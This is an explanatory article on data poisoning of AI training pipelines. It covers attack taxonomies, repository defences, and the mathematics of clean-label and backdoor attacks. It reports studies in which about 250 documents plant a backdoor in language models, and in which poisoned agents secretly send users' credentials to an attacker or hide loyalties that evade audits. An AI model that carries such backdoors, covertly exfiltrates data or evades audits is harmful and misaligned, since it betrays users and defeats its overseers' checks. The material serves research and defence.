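# Data poisoning of AI training pipelines, and defence through curated and adversarially augmented data repositories

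## Training pipelines, data repositories and what counts as poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate adding, changing or removing of training data to change how the trained model behaves. It is possible because machine-learning models learn from examples rather than follow handwritten rules. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs fit a large set of examples, so anyone who can change the examples can influence the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the paper's taxonomy to give later standards and guidance a shared vocabulary.

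One proposed defence against poisoning is to train models from a data repository, a maintained and versioned store of training or test data. Whether this helps depends on how data reach a model and who can change them along the way.

### From web page to trained model

The training pipeline of a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, begins with programs called crawlers, which download web pages in bulk. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. That is too much for any staff to read, and almost anyone can add to it by putting up a website or adding material to pages that someone else runs. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines material that third parties inject into web pages and tracks whether it lasts through crawling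 and the steps that follow.

Extraction software strips menus, code and layout from each page and keeps the text. Filters then discard duplicates, spam and whatever else the developer's rules or scoring models mark as poor. Direct access to these steps is limited to the developer's employees and the outside groups whose ready-cleaned collections many developers download. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that cleaning a very large web scrape is either very difficult or removes a good deal of usable data.

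The remaining data go into pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token. The data should no longer change at this point, but they are still stored on servers where an insider or an intruder might alter them.

A freshly pretrained model mostly just continues text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It teaches the model to follow instructions by showing it requests paired with good responses. Developers rarely write all of these pairs themselves. They often rely on crowdsourcing and open-source contributions, which are hard to vet, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that developers also use external contractors, whose ranks an adversary could infiltrate.

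The last stage of training uses human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Hired raters can write to these data, as can ordinary users where a developer trains on reactions from the public. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends that organisations protect user feedback to the same standard as training data.

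Pretraining is the stage most open to poisoning by outsiders. The main distinction in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) is that anyone can put text on the web for a crawler to find, whereas poisoning a later stage requires access that ordinary web users lack. This is generally true, but an outsider can also poison a fine-tuning set that accepts contributions from volunteers by becoming one.

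Many organisations do not run the whole training pipeline themselves. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three arrangements: training from scratch on outside data, fine-tuning a downloaded model, and outsourcing all training to another firm. A downloaded model carries the effects of the data it was first trained on. A dishonest contractor can compromise the model without altering the customer's data, because the contractor controls the training. NIST's taxonomy classes attacks that use control over a model's parameters as "model poisoning", separate from data poisoning.

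### What counts as poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition, alteration or removal of training data to change what a model will do. The data may already be in the training set or on their way into it. The person responsible wants the change to come about through training, so that it remains in the model's parameters afterwards. An attempt that a filter catches still counts as attempted poisoning.

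Published definitions of poisoning differ slightly. Vassilev and colleagues describe an adversary who inserts or modifies training samples. They do not mention deletion, although an insider who deletes every record of a drug's side effects could do as much harm as one who forges records. Cinà and colleagues define poisoning as manipulation that degrades the model's performance. This definition suits a road-sign classifier but fits a language model less well, because an attacker might nudge the model towards favouring one brand of shoes without changing its score on any standard test. Neither definition requires the poisoned data to be false. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example has a label that looks correct to a person.

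Poisoning must be intentional, so accidental errors do not count. NIST's taxonomy excludes ordinary inaccuracy, and *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) likewise divides AI failures into intentional and unintentional ones. A model learns the same thing from a false sentence regardless of who wrote it or why. The distinction matters for defence because accidental errors do not change in response to a filter, whereas an attacker who learns how the filter works can rewrite the poison and try again.

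Adversarial examples do not meet the condition of access. They are inputs altered, often slightly, to make a finished model err without changing its parameters, such as a stop sign with a sticker that leads a car's vision system to misread it. Backdoor attacks involve both poisoning and a manipulated input. The attacker first poisons the training data to plant behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, then gives the finished model an input containing that signal. Vassilev and colleagues remark that no other attack in the literature needs control of both the training data and the model's input.

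Prompt injection also happens after training. Applications commonly combine the developer's instructions, the user's question and outside text into one input, and the model has no separate channel to distinguish instructions from data. An attacker who gets text into that input can therefore give the model instructions. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) places prompt injection at deployment, and poisoning mainly at pretraining and fine-tuning.

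People most often confuse poisoning with attacks on the documents that a model looks up while in use, partly because many researchers use the same word for both. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of documents and pastes the best matches into the model's input before the model answers. Someone who alters one of those documents changes the answer, but only while the document stays in the store. The effect of poisoned training data remains in the model even if someone takes down the source web page after training. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) reasonably argue that "poisoning" is too vague on its own, since people apply it to pretraining data, retrieval documents, a chatbot's stored memories and even monitoring logs. These cases can also overlap. If a company saves its chatbot's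 conversations and trains the next version on them, text that an attacker slipped into a conversation becomes training data.

### Four hard examples

If someone who sincerely believes that a herb cures diabetes publishes a page saying so, a crawler collects the page, and a model learns the claim from it, the error is accidental. The writer had access to the training data through the crawler, and the page affected the model, but the writer did not intend to influence any model. If a second person copies the same page onto five hundred sites so that chatbots will repeat the claim, that is poisoning, even though the text is identical.

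An outdated fact is a simpler case. A page that gives last decade's recommended dose was correct when it was written, and nobody intended the model's mistake. But an insider who removes the newer pages from a dataset, or quietly restores last year's copy, so that the model keeps giving the old answer has poisoned the dataset by removal.

A company that floods the web with praise of its product is harder to judge. Companies have always advertised, and praise written for human readers or for search rankings reaches training sets as a by-product. It becomes poisoning when one of the company's aims is to change what models recommend, even if all of the praise is true. If the company is targeting only a chatbot that searches the web as it answers, it is tampering with the documents the chatbot looks up, not with training data, though it may well use the same pages to do both. Intent leaves no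 reliable mark on the text, so a filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish a campaign from the praise of a thousand real customers. Provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it, gives somewhat better evidence, such as that all thousand accounts were opened in the same week.

The fourth example is an artist who alters images before posting them, so that a model trained on copies will learn the wrong thing and developers will be discouraged from copying. This meets all three conditions, so it counts as poisoning even though the artist owns the images and many people would sympathise. The term "attacker" describes a role and does not imply that the person is in the wrong. An artist who alters images only to stop an existing model from reading them has made adversarial examples. Printing a visible signature across a picture to deter human copiers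 is neither poisoning nor an adversarial example.

### What the attacker wants

NIST's taxonomy sorts poisoning by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning aims to make the model worse at nearly everything, until it is of little use. Targeted poisoning aims to cause a chosen error on a few particular inputs without changing how the model handles the rest. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, phrase or visual pattern.

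A defender's chance of noticing an attack depends heavily on which of these goals the attacker has. Vassilev and colleagues observe that general damage usually shows up in ordinary performance measures, but they call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against." Backdoors are designed to stay hidden. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* assumes an attacker who wants the model to keep its normal behaviour and abilities whenever the trigger is absent. A standard evaluation is unlikely to contain the trigger, so it can miss the backdoor entirely. The company in the third example, if it is poisoning at all, has a targeted aim, because it cares about questions on one kind of product and would like everything else to work well.

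### The case for a data repository

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) compares public datasets, pretrained models and code libraries to a shared well with many contributors. It proposes a repository of "known-good versions" of the most important ones, which researchers would score for security and reliability. In current proposals, a repository that protects a model has four properties.

| Property | What it requires | Poison it could stop |
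|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | The data used in training are exactly the data that the curators approved | Changes by an intruder or insider after approval |
| Current | Curators add new data and correct or withdraw entries that later knowledge has overtaken | Poison that comes to light after it entered the store |
| Of high quality | The data are accurate, relevant, free of needless duplicates and documented | Spam, gibberish, wrong labels, mass copies |
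| Adversarially inclusive | The store holds known attack examples with correct labels or responses | Attacks that resemble those examples |

The usual tool for the first property is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The NSA and its partners recommend using hashes and having whoever revises the data digitally sign each revision. Horvitz and colleagues wanted training data to be under version control, as program code is. They also wanted developers to keep up with new methods of attack, so "current" covers facts about attackers as well as facts about the world. Adversarial augmentation, which adds attack examples to a repository, differs slightly from adversarial training, which generates new examples against the model as it learns.

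The first two properties are in tension. NSA and its partners prefer an append-only store, so that nobody can rewrite its past, but they concede that curators may need to delete older material that is no longer relevant. "Unaltered" therefore has to mean that nobody has made an unauthorised or unrecorded change.

With the terms in place, the case for repositories is short:

1. A model learns what its training data teach.
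2. Outsiders can write some of those data.
3. Each of the four properties blocks some poison.
4. So a developer who keeps all four lowers the risk of poisoning.

The first premise is largely correct but incomplete. A saboteur who tampers with the training code or directly with the parameters needs no data, and a data repository offers no protection against that. The second premise follows from how training data is collected, though its extent is debatable because text on a web page must still get through extraction and filtering before any model learns from it.

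The third premise is the most doubtful. A hash shows that a file has not changed since a curator approved it, so a file that was already poisoned when it was approved will always pass the check. Filters that look for bad writing will catch little of the poison that is well written, and a collection of known attacks cannot include those nobody has noticed yet. Stopping only some of the poison may also not be enough. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* cites earlier work finding that successful poisoning needs surprisingly few documents. If so, a filter that removes most of an attacker's pages might still leave enough to succeed. An incomplete defence can still be worth having, however. Lohn found in 2021 that machine-learning libraries generally did not check hashes on the data they downloaded, so even this basic measure would have fixed an existing weakness.

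## How poisoned examples change what a model learns

An attacker who poisons data never touches the model. The developer trains it, so the attacker has to predict what training will do with the altered data. Cinà and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem with two levels. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker chooses the poisoned examples P so as to

maximise S(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ).

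D is the clean training data, and D ∪ P is the mixture that the developer trains on. θ is the model's parameters, and θ\* is the set of parameters that training produces. L is the training loss, which grows as the model's outputs depart from the answers in the training data. S is the attacker's score for the finished model. The attacker can choose P only within limits, such as altering no more than 1% of the dataset or changing each image too slightly for a person to notice.

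S depends on the attacker's goal. If the goal is general damage, S is the model's loss on clean test data, so the attacker tries to increase roughly the same quantity that the developer is minimising. For a targeted attack, S is high when the model gives the attacker's answer on a few chosen inputs and normal answers on everything else. S is the same for a backdoor attack, except that the chosen inputs contain the trigger.

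The lower level is difficult because the attacker would in principle have to retrain the model to see the effect of each change to P. That is feasible for a small statistical model. For a deep neural network, an exact solution would mean tracing the effect of every altered pixel through the whole of training, which *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) calls intractable. Much of the research on poisoning has looked for ways to predict the result with less computation.

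### General damage

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, work out what a small poison share e does when the loss is smooth. Without poison, training ends at parameters θ₀, the lowest point of the clean loss, where its gradient (its slope in each direction) is zero. Poison tilts this surface. The tilt is e times g, where g is the gradient of the loss on the poison minus the gradient of the loss on the clean data, both taken at θ₀. The parameters then slide downhill until the curvature of the clean loss, H, produces an equal slope in the other direction:

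θ\* − θ₀ ≈ −e H⁻¹ g

Because the formula contains the inverse of the curvature, the parameters move far in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat and very little where it curves sharply. The extra loss on clean test data is about ½ e² gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g, where G is the curvature of the test loss. The share e is squared because θ₀ is at a minimum, where the slope is zero and the loss rises with the square of a small parameter change.

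Estimating a mean is the simplest case. The model has one parameter, θ, and its loss is the average of ½(x − θ)² over the data, which is lowest when θ equals the mean. Suppose the clean data have mean 0, and poison with mean 10 makes up 1% of the training set. The curvature H is 1. At θ₀ = 0 the clean gradient is 0 and the poison gradient is −10, so g = −10. The estimate moves by −0.01 × (−10) = 0.1, and the excess loss is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. If the attacker doubles the poison share to 2%, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the excess loss quadruples to 0.02.

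The damage depends on the values of the poisoned examples as well as their number. If the same 1% share had values around 100, the estimate would move to 1 and the excess loss would be a hundred times larger, though values that extreme would be easy to spot.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how much a well-chosen training example can raise a model's error. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes, and only the training points close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect its position. The boundary shifts smoothly when one point moves slightly, so Biggio and colleagues could calculate which way to move a poisoned point to raise the error fastest. They started with a real example under the wrong label, then repeatedly moved it slightly and recomputed the boundary until the error stopped rising.

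The attack was tested on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with only 100 training images for each pair. With one randomly mislabelled image in the training set, the error rate was 2–5%. After the attack altered that image, the error rate rose to 15–20%. The changes were visible, with the bottom of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. This was a worst case because the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the entire training set. Results also varied considerably between runs because the datasets were so small.

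General damage is harder to inflict on deep networks. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues reviewed clean-label attacks of this kind, which required the attacker to alter a large fraction of the training set. The researchers concluded that nobody yet knew whether such attacks could do serious harm in practice.

### Damage in language models

Halder and colleagues found that the smooth theory did not hold for their language models. If it held, cutting the share of poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth, so a developer could largely ignore small amounts of untargeted poison. The researchers pretrained models of between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text with various shares of poison. The poison consisted of conversations in which the user's message contained a rare character repeated ten times and the reply was either random gibberish or French text translated from an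 English document.

Such conversations could plant a backdoor, but Halder and colleagues measured the damage to ordinary ability. They compared each poisoned model with a model of the same design, trained for the same length on clean data, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On clean text, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly C eᵃ, where e is the poison share, C is a constant and the exponent a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed with model size and training progress. An exponent below 2 makes small shares more harmful than the smooth theory predicts. If a were 1.3, for example, cutting the poison share to a tenth would cut the damage to about a twentieth, compared with a hundredth if a were 2.

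Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth loss cannot produce such a fractional exponent. If a power series describes the losses near θ₀, then the damage is also a power series in e, which contains only whole-number powers. The first power drops out because θ₀ is a minimum, so the leading term is normally e².

Their candidate combines limited training time with a very uneven loss surface. Training progresses faster in steep directions than in flat ones. After a training time T, the model has nearly finished with directions of curvature well above 1/T and has barely started on those well below it. If many directions are nearly flat, some always remain unfinished. As T grows, the unlearned part of the clean data shrinks as T to the power −β, while the influence of the poison, which has most leverage in the flat directions, grows as T to the power γ. The two effects balance at a training time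 that depends on the poison share e, and this dependence breaks the smoothness. At the balance point, the damage grows as e to the power 2β/(β + γ). With β = 1 and γ = ½, the exponent is 4/3.

The proof about smooth losses is solid, but the explanation for language models is still a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues found evidence of many nearly flat directions in a 168-million-parameter model, but they had to assume that their training runs ended near the balance point. A simpler possibility is that the models stopped training early. They would then not be quite at the minimum of the test loss, so the first power of e would not drop out, and over a narrow range of poison shares the sum of a linear and a squared term can look much like a fractional power. Halder and colleagues accept the linear term as an explanation for their smaller models but not for the larger ones. Experiments at much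 smaller poison shares, which they leave to future work, would help to decide between the two explanations.

Their paper also includes a simplified, exactly solvable regression model that helps clarify when clean data protect a model. Clean examples dilute the poison if many of them bear on a parameter, but if only a few do, one poisoned example can dominate. The poison share mainly determines how many parameters this happens to. In one version of the model, the damage is proportional to the poison share when clean data are ample but to its square root when they are scarce. With scarce clean data, removing 99% of the poison therefore removes only 90% of the damage.

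### Targeted errors with correct labels

An attacker who wants to cause one particular error can choose poison whose gradient moves the parameters so that the model's answer changes on the target input and little else. The crudest way is to add the target to the training set with the wrong label. This works because neural networks can fit almost any training set, but anyone who checks the labels will see it. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by using examples whose labels are correct.

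Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made images that look like one thing to a person and another to the network. Each poisoned image is the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target, the image the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and b is an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants the model to choose instead. The function f gives the network's internal description of an image, which is the output of its second-to-last layer. The first term pulls the poisoned image's internal description towards the target's. The second keeps the poisoned image looking like b, and β (unrelated to the exponent above) sets the balance between them. A person labels the result as an ordinary member of b's class. When the developer trains on it, the network's boundary shifts to put the poisoned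 image in that class, and the target tends to end up there too because its internal description is so similar.

In their first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues took a trained network and retrained only its final layer to tell dogs from fish. They did this 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned image, and the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2% on average, from 99.5%. However, the setup favoured the attacker because the final layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

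The attack was much weaker when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network adjusted its early layers so that it grouped a poisoned frog with the other frogs again, and the boundary barely moved. They needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, to reach success rates of up to 60%. They also assumed that the attacker knew the network's parameters. Zhu (2019) dropped this assumption and produced poisoned images that also work on networks the attacker has not seen (*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*).

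When a developer trains a network from scratch, the attacker has no fixed internal representation to target. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack in this setting. It approximates the two-level problem by simulating a few steps of training and calculating how the poison changes the result. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this requires as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, which makes it infeasible for large datasets.

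Their own method, gradient matching, is far cheaper. The attacker makes slight changes δᵢ to a set of training images xᵢ, which keep their correct labels yᵢ, until

Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) points in nearly the same direction as ∇L(t, wrong label).

∇L is the gradient of the loss, which training follows downhill. The left side is the combined gradient of the poisoned images, and the right side is the gradient the developer's model would receive if the target were in the training set with the wrong label. Training uses only the gradient, so when the two sides point the same way, the poisoned images have nearly the same effect as the mislabelled target would. Every step that fits them also teaches the model the wrong answer for the target, even though the target is not in the dataset.

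Ideally the gradients would match at every stage of training, but their size changes too much. Geiping and colleagues therefore match only their direction, using a single clean model trained in advance. They show mathematically that the loss on the attacker's wrong answer keeps falling as long as the directions stay aligned and the training steps are small enough. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, they made a newly trained network misclassify a chosen image by changing 0.1% of the training images, and no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In their illustration, altered pictures of labradors cause a network to mistake an otter for a dog.

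The attacker in these experiments knew the network's architecture, but not its random starting parameters or the order of the training images. The attacker also has to choose the target in advance, which is a more serious limitation. Cinà and colleagues note that an attack designed for specific test images is not expected to work on others, even from the same class. For example, someone who wants a scanner to pass a particular suitcase may not know exactly what image the scanner will take.

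### Backdoors

With a backdoor, the attacker can choose the input later, as long as they can add the trigger to it. A backdoor is also easier for a model to learn, because the clean data contain no counterexamples.

Suppose a classifier has an extra input z, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, and a weight w that multiplies z. Every clean example has z = 0, so w does not affect the model's output on clean examples, and training on them does not change w. Only the poisoned examples determine w. The clean loss is flat in this direction, so the formula −e H⁻¹ g, which requires some curvature in every direction, does not apply. Adding more clean examples would not help, because they would also have z = 0. This may partly explain why about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

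Real networks have no separate input for the trigger. They have to learn to detect it with parameters that also do other work, so the separation is less perfect. But Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) found in *BadNets* that networks do learn this. They played a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a customer. In their first experiment, the trigger was one bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit, where every clean image was dark. They added copies of training images with the bright pixel and a false label, and tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. In every case, the network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99.9% of test images with the pixel, while its error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when images with the pixel made up 10% of the training data, a large share by later standards.

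Gu and colleagues trained a detector of American traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it had a small sticker on it. They tried three stickers.

| Model | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not poisoned | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
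| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

The traffic-sign networks had three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that pick out visual features) that were active only when the sticker was present. These neurons remained after the network's final layers were retrained on clean Swedish signs. Adding the trigger to signs lowered the retrained network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop of only 2.5 points for a version without the backdoor. Retraining on clean data had weakened the backdoor without removing it, presumably because those data did not contain the trigger.

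A trigger can be much subtler than a sticker. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists writing style among the triggers for text. Cinà and colleagues report that face-recognition systems have learned to respond to sunglasses. They also describe backdoors that attackers planted without changing any labels, for example by adding a faint wave pattern to images.

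### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the fraction of test examples it gets right. In the idealised case above, changing w has no effect on clean examples, so a test on clean examples gives the same result with and without the backdoor. Real networks come close to this. In one of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues trained a network to read every digit with the trigger as the next digit up. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the unpoisoned network, so a customer who chose between the two by their accuracy on clean images would have picked the one with the backdoor.

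A targeted attack is just as hard to detect from average accuracy. Even if the target were among the 1,099 test images in the dog-and-fish experiment, misclassifying it would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Developers often set aside a random part of their dataset for testing. If an attacker has already poisoned the dataset, some poisoned examples end up in the test set with the attacker's labels, and the test counts the backdoor's answers as correct. Clean test data from a separate source avoid this error, but they do not contain the trigger, so the test still misses the backdoor.

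Checking accuracy on each class separately sometimes helps. The bomb sticker lowered average accuracy by only 2.9 points, but it lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs by 12 points, which a developer might have noticed. However, this check requires a clean model for comparison, and an attacker can try several triggers and keep the one that does the least damage. The flower, for example, left average accuracy slightly higher than before.

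A developer also cannot try every possible trigger. The digit images are 28 by 28 pixels, so a single bright pixel could be in any of 784 places, which would be easy to check. But there are more than 15 billion ways to choose four pixels, and a sentence offers far more possibilities. This is one reason some detection methods examine a model's internal activity, where a trigger can leave traces such as the neurons that Gu and colleagues found.

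## Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

Researchers long measured an attack's strength by the share of the training data that the attacker poisons, such as 0.1%. If a backdoor needs a fixed share, large models are well protected, because developers train them on more data and the attacker has to write more documents to reach that share. If a fixed number of documents is enough, adding clean data does not protect the model.

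### Attacks with a fixed share

For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, and consisted of invented conversations designed for one of four attacks. In three, a trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another or treat a false comparison as true, such as that California is larger than Texas.

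The researchers then fine-tuned each model on clean conversations and trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, much as a developer would. Three of the four attacks still worked afterwards. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. The attack on safety training failed, and the models poisoned with it gave unsafe answers no more often than clean models.

Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller shares of the gibberish poison. The poison still clearly worked at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. Every model was trained on the same amount of data, so the count and share of poison always fell together, and the experiment could not show which mattered.

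### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 paper by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the data for each of these eight setups, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

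Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then by random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which depends on the probability pᵢ that a language model gives to each of the n tokens in a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

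If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because most words are fairly predictable, and random tokens have very high perplexity. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that level.

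The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with what an attacker would need if the old figure of 0.1% were required.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
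|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The largest model in the table was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents had a similar effect on both. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution, so this comparison alone does not prove that the amount of clean data is irrelevant. The runs with half and double the usual data are a better test because they hold model size constant. In those runs the effect also depended on the number of poisoned documents, but they cover only a fourfold range of clean data.

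The result also agrees with the earlier one more closely than the headline findings suggest. The number of poisoned tokens needed to produce gibberish was between 168,000 and 420,000 for Souly and colleagues and between 100,000 and 1 million for Zhang and colleagues, although the two teams used different documents and measured success at different stages.

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original run. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack succeeded at similar rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

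If an attack succeeds once a certain number of poisoned documents get through, the percentage of poison a filter removes is of little use to a defender by itself. A filter that catches 90% of the poison stops an attacker who has placed 1,000 documents, because only 100 remain, but it leaves 250 when the attacker has placed 2,500, which is enough for the attack to succeed.

### Why the count can dominate

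The classifier with a separate trigger input, from the previous section, can serve as an illustration, since only poisoned examples change its weight w. In training, software takes a batch of B examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters by that average times the learning rate η. If each of N poisoned examples contributes a push of about c, then one pass through the data changes w by roughly

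η c N / B

The number of clean examples does not appear in this expression. With twice as much clean data, training takes about twice as many steps, but the extra steps do not change w. The share would matter if the developer used a fixed number of steps regardless of dataset size, because the model would then train on fewer poisoned examples as the clean data grew.

Real training differs from this picture in several ways. Real networks have no separate trigger input, so training on clean examples can gradually undo the effect of the poisoned ones. Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a weight that isn't reinforced fades. Developers also change the learning rate and batch size. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at one-sixteenth of the highest learning rate they tried, the number of poisoned examples needed for an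 80% attack success rate rose from 20 to 90.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on how they are spaced through training. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch of Pythia's training data, the attack needed more of them in total. With fully poisoned batches, it worked after about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, so extra copies within one update add less. If an attacker's pages are scattered through a web crawl, the poison is already well spaced without further effort.

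The illustration also predicts that a backdoor strengthens steadily with each example, which does not explain why 100 documents failed outright. Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a more developed theory in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. They exactly solve a model of a single artificial neuron to find how strong, and therefore how visible, a trigger must be at a given poison share. If the neuron can only weigh its raw inputs, a share 100 times smaller requires a trigger 10 times stronger. If it can also learn a new feature that responds to the trigger, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times stronger. Experiments on small image datasets showed the same advantage for networks that learn features. The theory helps explain why dilution protects so little, but it does not predict that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant, because the share still matters.

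### Fine-tuning and more complex behaviour

Researchers can vary the amount of clean data much more in fine-tuning because the datasets are small. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They estimate, from a formula fitted to these results, that an 80% attack success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and 34 in the larger, but caution that other formulas would fit about as well. For the switch to German, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, also in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

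In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour than these in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. Once the date in its instructions reached 2026, the agent did what the user asked but also sent the user's credentials to an attacker, without mentioning it. They did 161 fine-tuning runs, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as installed when it worked at least 90% of the time.

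Pallakonda and colleagues found that no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when the dataset was so small that 750 would have been 49% of it. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. When they grouped the runs by the share of poisoned examples, they found no steady trend. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with the same data and almost the same training loss had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

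*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a similar threshold for a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which began working abruptly between 640 and 832 poisoned examples. In the same paper, the share of poisoned data made little difference to how often a hidden loyalty appeared. It appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of tests when poison made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies from a few dozen to around a thousand, depending on the behaviour, the model and the training settings. Larger models may need fewer. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters learned a backdoor from fewer examples than one with 1.5 billion, though the results at the higher poison counts come from single runs.

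### When the share matters

Clean data protect a model better when they bear on the same behaviour as the poison, as with the general loss of quality that Halder and colleagues measured. The same should be true when the poison teaches a false belief that needs no trigger. If thousands of clean documents give the correct areas of Texas and California, the attacker has to compete with those documents, but not with the rest of the web. The relevant figure is then the poisoned share of the text on that question, which may be large even when the poisoned share of all the training data is tiny. None of the experiments above tested this directly.

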